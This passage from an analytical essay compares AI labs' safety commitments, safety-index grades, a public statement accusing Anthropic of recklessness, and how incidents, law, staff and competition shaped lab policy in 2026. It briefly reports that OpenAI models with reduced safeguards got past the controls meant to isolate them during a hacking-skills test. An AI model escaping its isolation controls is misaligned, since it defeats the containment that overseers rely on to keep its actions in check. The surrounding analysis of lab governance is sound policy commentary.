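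The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and used it to grade the public disclosures of 16 companies. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%, and Apple, which joined in 2024, scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

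These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct, so a company with excellent secret defences would get no credit for them. OpenAI's high score also doesn't reflect its pledge of computing power, which wasn't one of the eight commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is broader. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 35 indicators, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and a panel of independent experts graded eight companies. The grades below are for the four labs whose leaders' visions are easiest to compare. They predate the events of 2026, including Anthropic's decision to drop its pause rule.

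| Lab | Chief executive's main visions by December 2025 | Grade, December 2024 | Grade, December 2025 | Score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One essay, 14,700 words | C | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | Two essays, about 2,900 words | D+ | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | No comparable essay | D+ | C | 2.08 |
| Meta | One letter, 616 words | F | D | 1.10 |

The two labs with the longest visions ranked first and second. But two unrelated rankings of four labs would agree at least this closely one time in six. DeepMind did much better than Meta, even though Zuckerberg had published a vision and Hassabis had published nothing comparable. DeepMind's grade also rose over the year without such a vision, though the institute changed some indicators and reviewers between editions.

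Anthropic's lead on safety commitments has an explanation that predates Amodei's essay. The founders were worried about safety, and the company had adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, before he wrote it. He wrote the essay partly to correct his reputation for pessimism, so the company's caution may have led to the positive vision.

The best grade was only a C+. No company got more than a D for "existential safety", its readiness to control AI at least as capable as people. The visions assume that someone will have solved the problem of controlling such AI.

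### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

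The signatories had different reasons to object. They include Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, depends on open models, and Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company. The signatories could not all have signed a statement that recommended what Anthropic should do instead.

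*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports three charges that the center made against Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic warns about self-improvement but presents it to investors as an advantage, and these positions are in tension. The second is that it weakened its scaling policy in February. This is true, but the center's statement is unfair to say Anthropic did so "quietly", since Kaplan explained the change to a national magazine.

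The third charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. In October the company faced criticism over leaked draft legislation that it had circulated privately to lawmakers. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode asked why anyone should trust the company after that. In Part 2, Amodei publicly opposed a broad ban on state laws and any weakening of liability, so critics can now compare Anthropic's lobbying with those positions.

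Amodei answered Calvin that Anthropic had always pursued a "race to the top", in which a careful lab at the frontier prompts its rivals to raise their standards. He developed this argument in Part 2, twelve days after the statement, writing that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

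Whether Anthropic is "safe" depends partly on what it is compared with. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, who lead the institute that gave it the highest grade of any lab, both signed the statement. They can think Anthropic is the best of the labs and still not good enough without contradicting themselves.

The statement used Anthropic's warnings and safety pledges against the company but didn't mention the promised cures. Publishing warnings has made Anthropic easier to accuse of hypocrisy, while publishing a positive vision hasn't, at least on this occasion.

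### Incidents, law, staff and competition

A vision that stays the same can't by itself explain why a lab changes course. Amodei's hopes for medicine hardly changed between October 2024 and November 2026, but in that time Anthropic kept its pause rule, then dropped it, called for a slowdown and delayed a model.

Incidents explain much of the shift in the second half of 2026. Amodei named the break-in at Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites it as a reason for stricter standards across the industry. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test their hacking skills, and the models got past the controls meant to isolate them.

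Law has had a smaller effect so far. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false claims about following the framework. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the law punishes broken promises, it may lead companies to make vaguer ones. Anthropic rewrote its policy eight weeks after the law took effect, but Kaplan gave competition as the reason.

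Staff can make a commitment harder to abandon. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Good practices could plausibly spread this way, but Amodei is describing his own company's success, and recruits who want the job have a reason to praise its values.

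Competition can therefore improve safety, but it also led Anthropic to drop its pause rule. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Altman and Greg Brockman made the same point in a post about shared limits on AI. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that this had hurt its competitive position. They did not specify exactly where the first limit should be or how a lab would pass the check.

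The spread of outside evaluators shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Anthropic promised in September to let them in. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin similar work at OpenAI. The race to the top may explain this, but so may a White House accord that recommended similar steps between the two announcements, and OpenAI's need to answer for its own break-in. Altman's visions may also have had some influence, but OpenAI had published three of them, including one in 2021, without inviting evaluators in on these terms.

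Amodei supports waiting periods, tests and a government veto. He draws on his vision most clearly when he explains why Anthropic won't go further, citing the benefits of AI as part of his case. Aguirre also expects great benefits, but he signed a statement accusing Anthropic of recklessness. The two men want many of the same cures but disagree about how long people should be prepared to wait for them.
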